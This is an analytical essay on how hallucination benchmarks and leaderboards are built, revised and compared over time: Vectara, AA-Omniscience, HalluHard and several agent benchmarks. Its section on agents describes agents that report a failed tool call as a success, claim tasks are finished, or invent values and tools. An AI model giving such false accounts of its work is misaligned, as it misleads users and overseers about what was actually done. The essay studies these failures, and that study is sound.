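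Reasoning made no useful difference to DeepSeek's model, which averaged 75.8% without it and 76.8% with it. Fan and colleagues conclude that some reasoning usually helps, but more doesn't reliably help. They suggest that extra effort produces longer answers with more claims that could be wrong. GPT-5.2 cited 647 different sources with no reasoning and 920 at high effort. But the judge sampled at most five claims from each response, so longer answers would raise the rate per claim only if the added claims were more likely to be wrong than the rest.

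The effect of reasoning also varies between programming languages. In Elixir, a less common language, reasoning cut GPT-5's rate from 62.0% of responses to 48.7%. In Python, its rate rose from 28.7% to 34.7%, and GPT-5.2's rose from 22.7% to 30.0%. Each language has only about 150 responses, so neither increase is convincing alone. If the pattern is real, though, the mix of languages on a test would affect how reasoning models compare with others.

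Hallucination rates also changed over the course of a conversation. In law, research and medicine, they rose. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, since between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn appeared again later. In programming the rate fell, which they attribute to conversations moving from broad requests to narrow fixes.

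Repeated mistakes are probably only part of the explanation. The model playing the user had instructions to make its legal follow-ups specific and focused on precedents, so later questions may have been harder. A tester could check this by correcting the earlier answers and then asking the same follow-up. If the hallucination rate stayed high, the cause would be the question rather than the earlier mistakes.

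The follow-ups also depend on what the tested model has already written, so models face different questions after the first turn. A model that begins with a detailed answer may receive a more detailed and difficult follow-up than one that begins vaguely. This is realistic, because people ask about what they have just read, but it makes the three-turn rate less comparable between models than the first-turn rate.

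In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about works by obscure artists and papers with fewer than 50 citations, and others about paintings and papers that don't exist. Models were more likely to decline the questions about invented items and to guess at the obscure real ones. A likely reason is that the training text contains a little information about an obscure painting, enough for the model to produce a plausible answer but not enough to get the painting's dimensions right.

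This is a problem for measuring a tendency to hallucinate with questions that have no answer. A model might decline every question about an imaginary chemist and still guess at the birthday of a real but obscure one. Testers would need both kinds of question, and the second kind is hard to keep equally difficult for every model, because a fact that is rare in one model's training text may be common in another's.

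### Whose score it is

A model's hallucination rate depends on its settings, instructions and tools as well as its weights, or parameters, though people usually attribute the rate to the weights alone. GPT-5.2's legal results, for example, range from 25.7% to 46.4% depending on a setting the user can change.

Leaderboards already reflect this, but inconsistently. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, the Hong Kong study ranks 37 models on one list: 20 general-purpose models, 15 reasoning models and two unified systems. The top two places go to GPT-5 (Thinking) and GPT-5 (Auto), two ways of running the same product.

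With agents, the surrounding software can matter even more. An agent uses a model to carry out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a program that searches a database or sends an email. The software that supplies the tools and returns their results is called a scaffold. Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did drastically better on one benchmark with a scaffold based on Claude Code than with the team's previous one. Correcting some grading errors added to the gain. The benchmark measures completed tasks rather than hallucination, but an agent's hallucination score would also depend on the scaffold.

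The hallucination rate published for a named model may change within a day. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the early copies and 2% in one from about two hours later, while the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance. Astra had the lower rate in both versions, but Sol's reported rate went from about three times Astra's to nearly five times. A company that had written any of these figures into a contract would need to know exactly which system and procedure produced it.

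### What agents get wrong

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a train ticket and the booking tool returns an error, but the agent replies that the ticket is booked and gives a reservation number. A closed-book test can't count this error because it only tests recall of facts learned in training.

Older tests of tool use don't count invented results either. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that these tests score planning, tool calls and the final answer, so an invented result and an honest report of failure get the same mark whenever both leave the answer wrong. Its benchmark starts after the model has made a valid tool call and scores whether the model reports the outcome truthfully.

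*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, sorts an agent's hallucinations into several types, including false claims that the task is finished, claimed actions that don't appear in the log, invented values such as names or customer numbers, and beliefs that a tool can do something it can't. A judge records whether each type occurred in a run, so a run with one invented customer number counts the same as a run with ten.

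Some of these errors never appear in what the model tells the user. For example, an agent may enter an invented customer number into a refund tool, send the money to the wrong person, and tell the user only that it has issued a refund, which is true. Definitions of hallucination that cover only false statements in the model's answer would not include the invented number.

Agents can also invent tools. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, counted 322 tool hallucinations across ten models and two ways of making calls, including calls to tools that don't exist and arguments that a tool doesn't accept. The models invented tools mainly when they wrote their calls as unrestricted text. A simple program can catch many of these errors by comparing each call with a list of real tools and their permitted arguments, but it can't catch a wrong argument that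 looks valid. An engineer could therefore improve an agent's score by changing the interface and leaving the model as it is.

*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tests agents that lack the right tool. In one task the agent has no tool, and in the other it has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The judge counts a hallucination if the agent invents a tool and its output, or tries to use the irrelevant one. The paper argues that strengthening a model's reasoning makes tool hallucination worse, whereas reasoning lowered GPT-5's average hallucination rate on HalluHard. These findings don't contradict each other, because the studies used different models and methods. If both are right, adding reasoning could improve a model's score for factual claims while making it a less reliable agent.

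Hallucinations are also harder to count, because one error can cause many others. If an agent invents an order number in its third step, the next nine steps may all be wrong even though each follows correctly from the one before. A scorer could count one hallucination or ten. *AgentHallu* (2026) addresses this by testing whether 13 models can find the step where a hallucination began and explain its cause, using 693 annotated runs. This measures how well models diagnose hallucinations, so it doesn't give a hallucination rate for the agents themselves.

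Choosing which total to divide by causes the same trouble here as it does with refusals. Suppose agents J, K and L each attempt 100 tasks, and a tool fails at first in 20 of them. J reports all 20 failures. K invents a result in all 20. L tries again, succeeds in 15 and invents a result in the other 5.

| Agent | Tasks completed | False reports, share of all tasks | False reports, share of uncompleted tasks |
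|---|---|---|---|
| J | 80 | 0% | 0% |
| K | 80 | 20% | 100% |
| L | 95 | 5% | 100% |

A completion score doesn't distinguish J from K, and the last column doesn't distinguish K from L, even though L gives its users far fewer false reports. L completes 15 more tasks than J but makes 5 more false reports, so J is the better choice only if the harm from one false report is more than three times the benefit of one completed task.

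Agents are easier to score than chatbots in one respect. A log records which tools ran and what they returned, so a scorer can often check an agent's report against the log without deciding what is true about the world. This check doesn't establish whether the tool results themselves were correct.

### Fixing a standard configuration

Defenders of a uniform score can reply that testers should fix the configuration, giving every model the same instructions, search tool, effort limit and scaffold. Governments similarly test the fuel economy of cars on a set driving pattern, and buyers find the figures useful even though few people follow that pattern exactly.

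This would make results easier to repeat and prevent anyone from choosing settings that make a model look better. But the fuel comparison works only because a car that uses less fuel than another in the test usually also uses less on the road. The reversals in HalluHard show that the ranking of language models can change with the settings. A standard test without search would rank GPT-5.2 ahead of Opus on medical guidelines, so a hospital that chose GPT-5.2 on that basis and then turned on search would be using the model with the higher hallucination rate.

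A single scaffold isn't neutral either, because a developer may train a model to work with particular tools. The HAL result shows how much an unfamiliar scaffold can conceal. If each developer supplies its own scaffold, the test is closer to what customers use, but the score partly measures the developer's engineering. HalluHard took a middle course by using each company's default search settings.

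Live search is also hard to standardize because the web changes. A tester could make every model search the same saved collection of pages, which would make results repeatable. But the collection would become outdated, and the test wouldn't measure how well a model finds recent information.

A publisher could report scores for two or three standard configurations instead of one, such as memory only, search up to a fixed limit, and a common set of tools, and give the date and settings with each result. A hospital that adds its own records and instructions would still need to test its own version. It would have to check about 430 answers from that version and 430 from the standard one to have a good chance of detecting that its version hallucinates in 10% of answers rather than the standard 5%, and it would have to repeat the check whenever the developer changed the model.

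## Whether scores keep their meaning over time

A model's hallucination score can change in meaning even when the model's settings stay the same, because the test changes. Publishers replace their detectors, questions and judges, and some of the facts behind the questions go out of date. Vectara has run its hallucination leaderboard since 2023, long enough to see how such changes affect scores.

### The same summaries with a new detector

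For its leaderboard, Vectara asks each model to summarize articles. Its detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that score below 0.5. Models sometimes refuse to summarize an article, so the leaderboard also lists an answer rate, the percentage of articles the model summarized.

The first test used 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail. According to an August 2025 copy of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the company calculated hallucination rates only on the 831 documents that every model had summarized. A model therefore couldn't improve its rate by refusing the difficult articles.

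The detector changed while this test was in use. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* describes a second version in April 2024, which could also handle French and German, and then version 2.1, for which the company launched a new leaderboard. A copy of the leaderboard from November 2023 shows what the rates were under the first version. For four models, the answer rate and the average length of a summary are identical in the two copies. GPT-4's summaries, for example, average 81.1 words in both. The company almost certainly scored the same summaries twice, so the detector explains the whole difference in their rates:

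| Model | November 2023 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 11.3% |

Llama 2 7B's hallucination rate went from about twice GPT-4's to more than six times GPT-4's. Under a contract that limited the rate to 10%, the model would have passed in 2023 and failed in 2025 with the same summaries.

The models' order changed much less than their rates. For the four models in the table plus GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, which are also in both copies, the rank correlation is about 0.93. The newer detector may well be more accurate, since Vectara reports that it detects hallucinations better than GPT-4 does. But readers had no way to convert the 2023 figures into 2025 figures, because two of the four rates in the table fell and two rose.

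### Twenty-five models within eleven summaries

By August 2025, the 25 best models on the leaderboard had hallucination rates between 0.6% and 1.9%, or 5 to 16 flagged summaries each on 831 articles. The leader, Ant Group's Finix-S1-32B, was so narrowly ahead that chance could explain its lead over any of the next 15 models, unless the models mostly failed on the same articles.

This is saturation, when the best models score too close together to tell apart. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already on the leaderboard in 2023, was still among the top 25, just ahead of GPT-4.1 (2.0%) and well ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 (4.2%). It may really have been that good at summarizing short news stories. If so, the test no longer measured much that would help a buyer choose among newer models.

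Saturation shrinks the real differences between models, without favoring any of them, until chance and the detector's mistakes determine the ranking. More articles would reduce the effect of chance but not the detector's mistakes, and a harder test helps only if the detector can still score it properly.

Summary length also affected the order. Gemini 2.0 Flash's summaries averaged 65 words and had a hallucination rate of 0.7%, while Claude 4 Sonnet's averaged 116 words and had a rate of 4.5%. Claude's rate was more than six times Gemini's per summary but less than four times Gemini's per word. A buyer who wanted fuller summaries might have preferred the per-word comparison.

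### A harder test with a different order

In late 2025, Vectara replaced the test, explaining that models had clustered at the top of the old leaderboard. The new test has over 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, each up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words) long. About half are simple, such as a first-person story about panic attacks, and the rest are complex, such as a manual on how a computer chip starts up.

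Most rates rose sharply. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries and didn't make the top 25. The company also named five other reasoning models with rates above 10%. Four of them had been on the old leaderboard, and the table compares them with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the new leader:

| Model | Old test, August 2025 | New test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.4% at high effort, 4.9% at minimal | above 10% |
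| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | above 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | above 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3%, or 7.7% for a later version | above 10% |

GPT-5 at high effort had half of Flash-Lite's hallucination rate on the old test, but it has at least three times Flash-Lite's rate on the new one. Even if the other four models kept their old order, the rank correlation between the two tests for these five would be only 0.7. The company singled out the reasoning models because their results were surprising, so the correlation for the whole leaderboard could be higher. But if the new test were harder by the same amount for every model, Flash-Lite would still have a higher rate than GPT-5.

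Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 did poorly on the new leaderboard, but both came within about five points of the best model on the FACTS grounded test, which has a similar task. Something specific to the leaderboard may explain part of their poor results, so those results don't establish that reasoning makes models worse at summarizing.

The articles are one possible explanation. Vectara found higher hallucination rates on complex articles than on simple ones, and generally on longer articles too. Vectara also changed the prompt. The old prompt asked for a concise summary of the core information, using only the passage. The new one also forbids inference, limits the summary to 20% of the original's length and supplies a sentence for the model to use if it can't summarize the text. A model that draws a sensible conclusion from an article now breaks an explicit rule, and models that reason at length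 may do this more often.

The length limit could matter even more. It allows summaries up to a fifth as long as the article, or 4,800 words for a 24,000-word article, while most summaries on the old test had between 60 and 120 words. Models don't have to use the full limit, but longer articles probably get longer summaries, and longer summaries raise a rate counted per summary. If each statement has a 0.5% chance of being unsupported, going from 10 statements to 40 more than triples the rate, from 5% to 18%.

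The detector has changed again too. DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a third-party profile of the project, lists the current version as HHEM-2.3. Because the articles, prompt and detector have all changed, nobody can tell from the published rates how much each contributed. To find out, the company would only need to run a few models on the old articles with the new prompt and score those summaries with both detectors. It could also publish separate rates for the short, simple articles in the new test, which most resemble the old ones. If GPT-5 also does badly on those, the difficulty of the articles isn't the main reason.

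The treatment of refusals changed in a less visible way. The old test scored every model on the same 831 articles, but the new one scores each model only on the articles it summarizes. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 10% of all articles, and on 40% of the hardest 5%. If it refuses the hardest 5%, its rate falls to 8.4%. Vectara acknowledges the problem, and its main chart includes only models that answered at least 95% of the time, but this model would just qualify.

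The company sells both the detector and a program that corrects hallucinations, and it offered them to readers at the end of its announcement. A test that famous models fail more than 10% of the time is better advertising for these products than one they fail 1% of the time. One of the company's own models was also fifth on the old leaderboard. Still, the clustering was real and visible in the old table. The new rates are harder for outsiders to check because the articles are private.

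### AA-Omniscience loses half its questions

Artificial Analysis revised its closed-book test, AA-Omniscience, in October 2026. It cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000, removing saturated questions and the 600 it had published. It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or had errors. The company warns that scores on the new version, v1.1, are not directly comparable with the old ones.

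This revision is easier to interpret than Vectara's because the same judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, graded both the last results on the old version and the first results on the new one. The company had switched to that judge in August. These are the figures for Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest effort. The last two rows can be calculated from the first two.

| | v1, September 2026 | v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67% | 68% |
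| Net score (correct minus incorrect) | 43 | 46 |
| Incorrect | about 24% | about 22% |
| Incorrect, as a share of questions not answered correctly | about 73% | about 69% |

Artificial Analysis reports that most models score lower on v1.1 and attributes this to the removal of saturated questions, but Fable's score rose slightly. With 3,000 questions, its net score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the rise could be due to chance. Corrections to the answer key could also have helped, because models now get credit for true answers that the old key marked wrong.

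Fable also overtook GPT-6 Astra. On the old version of Jackson and colleagues' test, Astra came first with 44, one point ahead of Fable. On v1.1, Fable is third and Astra isn't in the top three. A one-point lead was never meaningful, so a change of leader can mean very little, and the new order doesn't show that the revision favored Fable.

Removing easy questions usually affects some models' scores more than others. Suppose model A gets 70 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, model B gets 50 right and 40 wrong, and each declines the other 10. The publisher then removes 20 questions that the best models always answer correctly. A had all 20 right, while B had 10 right and 10 wrong. A's net score falls from 50 to 37.5 and B's rises from 10 to 12.5, so A's lead shrinks from 40 points to 25 though neither model has changed. A's rate over misses stays at 67%, because it missed none of the removed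 questions, while B's falls from 80% to 75%.

Earlier changes of judge had smaller effects. The company replaced its first judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, after the model was deprecated, the stage before a developer withdraws it. The company switched again in August 2026 and updated every published result at the same time (Artificial Analysis, 2026). That release also changed the judges of two other tests and updated a fourth. Most models moved by less than a point on the company's overall index, though Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. The new judges therefore shifted all models almost equally, at least on an index in which AA-Omniscience is one of many parts.

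A score can also change meaning as people repeat it. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, and defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. The two figures add up to 142%, so they can't both be shares of the same total. The 88% is a share of the questions the model didn't answer correctly. A reader who relied on the stated definition would think the model was wrong about twice as often as it was.

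### Leaked questions, old facts and wrong keys

A leaked question helps only the models whose training text contains it, so leaks change the models' ranking as well as their scores. Vectara's old test was exposed to this because the company published the source articles along with every model's summaries, and any developer could have trained on them. The new articles are private, which is a good reason to trust the new ranking more.

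Artificial Analysis can check for leaks because it publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest private. A model that has trained on the published questions should do better on them than on the private ones. At the launch of v1.1, Artificial Analysis compared scores on the two sets across 86 models. The correlation was 0.991, and the average difference was only 0.2 points.

This shows that the two sets are about equally difficult, which makes later comparisons possible. It doesn't yet show that the new test is free of leaks, since the developers of those models had little or no time to train on the new public questions. If models released in 2027 score 5 points higher on the public set than on the private set, training on the public questions would be the obvious explanation. The check is much weaker for a single model. If the public set has 600 questions, as in the first version, the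 difference between one model's two scores has a margin of error of about 7 points. The check also can't detect a leak of the private questions, or training on the publications that both sets come from.

Changing facts are a particular problem for closed-book tests. Suppose a medical guideline sets a maximum daily dose of 40 mg and later lowers it to 20 mg. A model trained before the change answers 40 mg, and a newer one answers 20 mg. If the publisher keeps the old answer key, the newer model's correct answer counts as a hallucination. If the publisher updates the key, the older model's score falls, though its answer was correct when it was trained. Either way, the models' ranking depends partly on when their developers collected the training text.

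Jackson and colleagues plan to keep their test relevant by updating the questions with recent data. That suits buyers, who want to know what a model gets wrong today, but it makes the test worse at measuring change. The publisher could instead put a date in the question and ask for the maximum dose as of January 2025. The right answer would then never change, but the test would gradually become one about history. A grounded test like Vectara's avoids this problem because it checks the model's output against the article, even after the article becomes outdated.

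Outdated answer keys distort scores gradually. If 2% of the answers change each year, then after three years a model that knows all the current facts will score about 6 points lower than one that knows only the old ones. That gap is small when the best models score 40%, but it is easily enough to change which model ranks first when several score above 90%.

Wrong answer keys also do more harm as models improve. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions contain errors. A model that gives the true answer to those questions and gets 99% of the others right would score 96%, and about three quarters of its recorded errors would be mistakes in the test. A weaker model that is right 40% of the time would have about 61 recorded errors per 100 questions, at most 3 of them from faulty keys. Faulty keys could therefore decide which of two strong models scores higher, though they barely affect a comparison of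 weak ones.

A model can get credit for a wrong answer if the answer key contains the same error, perhaps because the model learned it from the web page the question writer used. A score above 97% on SimpleQA would be suspicious because it would mean that the model agreed with some of the test's errors, which is more likely if it had seen the test.

Correcting the answer keys raises the scores of truthful models and lowers the scores of models that matched the errors. The corrections are clearly worth making, but the new scores can't be compared with the old ones unless the publisher also regrades the old answers.

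### Training towards the score

Developers have reasons to care about their position on these lists. Intel's *Vectara*, a page of testimonials for developers, promotes Intel's Neural-Chat-7B model by its result on Vectara's leaderboard. A later version of this small model had a hallucination rate of 2.6% in August 2025, lower than Claude Opus 4.1's 4.2%. Because a version of HHEM is public, any developer can generate several summaries, score them with the detector and train a model on the one that scores best. The Intel model's low rate doesn't show that Intel did this.

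The model would learn some real faithfulness, but also a style that the detector tends to pass. In the extreme case, a model that copied the first two sentences of every article would almost never hallucinate, but it would be useless for summarizing a contract. The leaderboard reports the average length of the summaries, which would give a clue, but not whether they cover the important points.

Google's Gemini models show how hard it is to tell such training from a real improvement. The Decoder reported a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro on AA-Omniscience. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a rate 38 points lower for its successor. A copy of the results from Artificial Analysis lists an accuracy of 56% for the older model and 55% for the newer one. So the newer model answered about as many questions correctly, but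 it gave false answers to about 23% of the questions instead of about 39%.

This is a large improvement for anyone who asks questions like those on the test, but what it means for everyone else is less clear. Google may have made the model more willing to admit ignorance in general, or it may have trained the model on the test's format, which is short factual questions with an explicit invitation to say "I don't know". The published scores fit both explanations. Artificial Analysis added the test to its main index in January 2026, so Google had a reason to work on it.

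A tester could check whether a newer model's better score reflects a general improvement by asking it and the older model for something in another format, such as a page about an obscure composer, without mentioning uncertainty. If the newer model also invents fewer details there, the improvement is general. If it invents as many as the older model, it has mostly learned to do well on one kind of test.

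The way the main index uses the score also creates some odd incentives. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Suppose Fable 5.1 were trained to answer correctly 1% of the questions, all of which it used to leave unanswered. Its accuracy would rise from 68% to 69%, which would add 0.1 points to the index. But its false answers, still 22% of all questions, would now be 71% of its misses instead of 69%, which would subtract 0.11 points. Fable would score slightly lower even though it answered more questions correctly and gave no more false answers. A developer training a model to maximize this index would therefore have no reason to teach it those answers.

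Training models to raise their score changes their ranking whenever some developers do more of it than others. It also weakens the connection between the score and what it was meant to measure, which can happen even if the test stays the same.

### Running the old models again

People who defend changing a test usually argue that the publisher can number each version and run the old models on the new one. If GPT-5 and its successor have both been run on v1.1, it doesn't matter that GPT-5 scored differently on v1. Artificial Analysis does much of this. It labels its versions, lists the changes in each and publishes a chart of models' scores on both versions of AA-Omniscience.

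This answer is good for anyone comparing models on the same day, but less useful to someone who needs a fixed number. Artificial Analysis used nine versions of its main index between January and November 2026, so a contract that required a certain score would have had to name the version and would have depended on the company continuing to run it.

The defense also depends on having the old models. A newsletter by Doroshenko in spring 2026 ranked a Claude model second of 367 entries on AA-Omniscience, though many entries were the same model at different settings. The comparison at the launch of v1.1 covered 86 models. In September, three small models had the lowest hallucination rates on the old version: MiniCPM5-1B at 1%, and two called G9v3 at 12% and 13%. None of them is among the lowest three on v1.1, even though the third-lowest rate there is 14%. The new questions may have raised all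 three rates, but it seems more likely that the company hasn't run these models on v1.1. Vectara likewise left out models it considered no longer in broad use when it launched its new test.

Leaving out old models saves money and hardly matters to buyers, but it means that anyone asking whether hallucination has become less common can look back only a year or two. Anyone can download an open model such as Llama 2 and test it for as long as suitable computers exist, whereas a closed model can be tested only until its developer withdraws access.

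Saved answers solve part of the problem. If only the detector or the judge changes, the publisher can score the old answers again without the model, as Vectara seems to have done with GPT-4's summaries from 2023. If the questions change, a withdrawn model can't answer the new ones, but the publisher can still compare it with newer models on the questions that both versions of the test share. Those questions are a biased selection because the publisher kept the ones that were still difficult, but they could serve as the anchors that a linked scale needs.

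Old entries need checking, too. A copy of AA-Omniscience's results from March 2026 gave Claude 4.1 Opus a hallucination rate of 0%, though its rate at launch had been about 49%. It is more likely that the website displayed a missing value as zero than that a model with 36% accuracy had stopped giving false answers, but Artificial Analysis listed the model first in its summary of the lowest rates.

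### Whether a score predicts errors in use

A hallucination score that keeps its meaning through all these changes is still of little use if models with good scores make as many errors in people's actual work as models with bad scores. Both publishers assume that models with better scores make fewer. Vectara calls its summarization test "a good analogue to determine how truthful the models are overall", but the weak correlation between the grounded and closed-book tests in FACTS counts against that. Vectara's narrower claim, that the score indicates how accurate models are when they answer from search results, is more plausible, but the leaderboard doesn't test it against errors in any working system.

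Jackson and colleagues argue that their index matches a model's usefulness in practice because it penalizes wrong guesses. This is an argument about how the formula should work. Supporting it would require showing that models with a higher index cause their users fewer problems, which neither publisher appears to have tried to do.

Vectara's change of test is a small piece of evidence, since the new articles are closer to what companies ask models to summarize. Suppose a company had picked a model in August 2025 to summarize long technical manuals. From the old scores, it would have expected an error in about one summary in 70 from GPT-5 at high effort, and one in 35 from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. On the new test, the rates are more than one in 10 for GPT-5 and about one in 30 for Flash-Lite. The old score predicted Flash-Lite's rate well and GPT-5's very badly, and the company could not have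 known from the old table which prediction to trust.

Tests based on real work could provide an easy first check. Artificial Analysis also runs 120 private legal tasks from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. In the latest version of this test, Artificial Analysis checks the finished documents against the source files and gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, however good the rest is. If models that do well on the legal questions in AA-Omniscience also produce fewer such documents, that would be some evidence that the short questions predict something useful. If they don't, a law firm could ignore the short questions.

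A proper study would use errors from an actual workplace. A company could send each request at random to one of ten models, have experts label a sample of the results and compare each model's error rate with its public score. Without random assignment, staff might send the hardest requests to the model they trust most, making it look worse than it is. The answer would still be rough, because with ten models an observed correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. Several companies would have to run the same study to narrow that interval, and repeat it after the next revision of the test.
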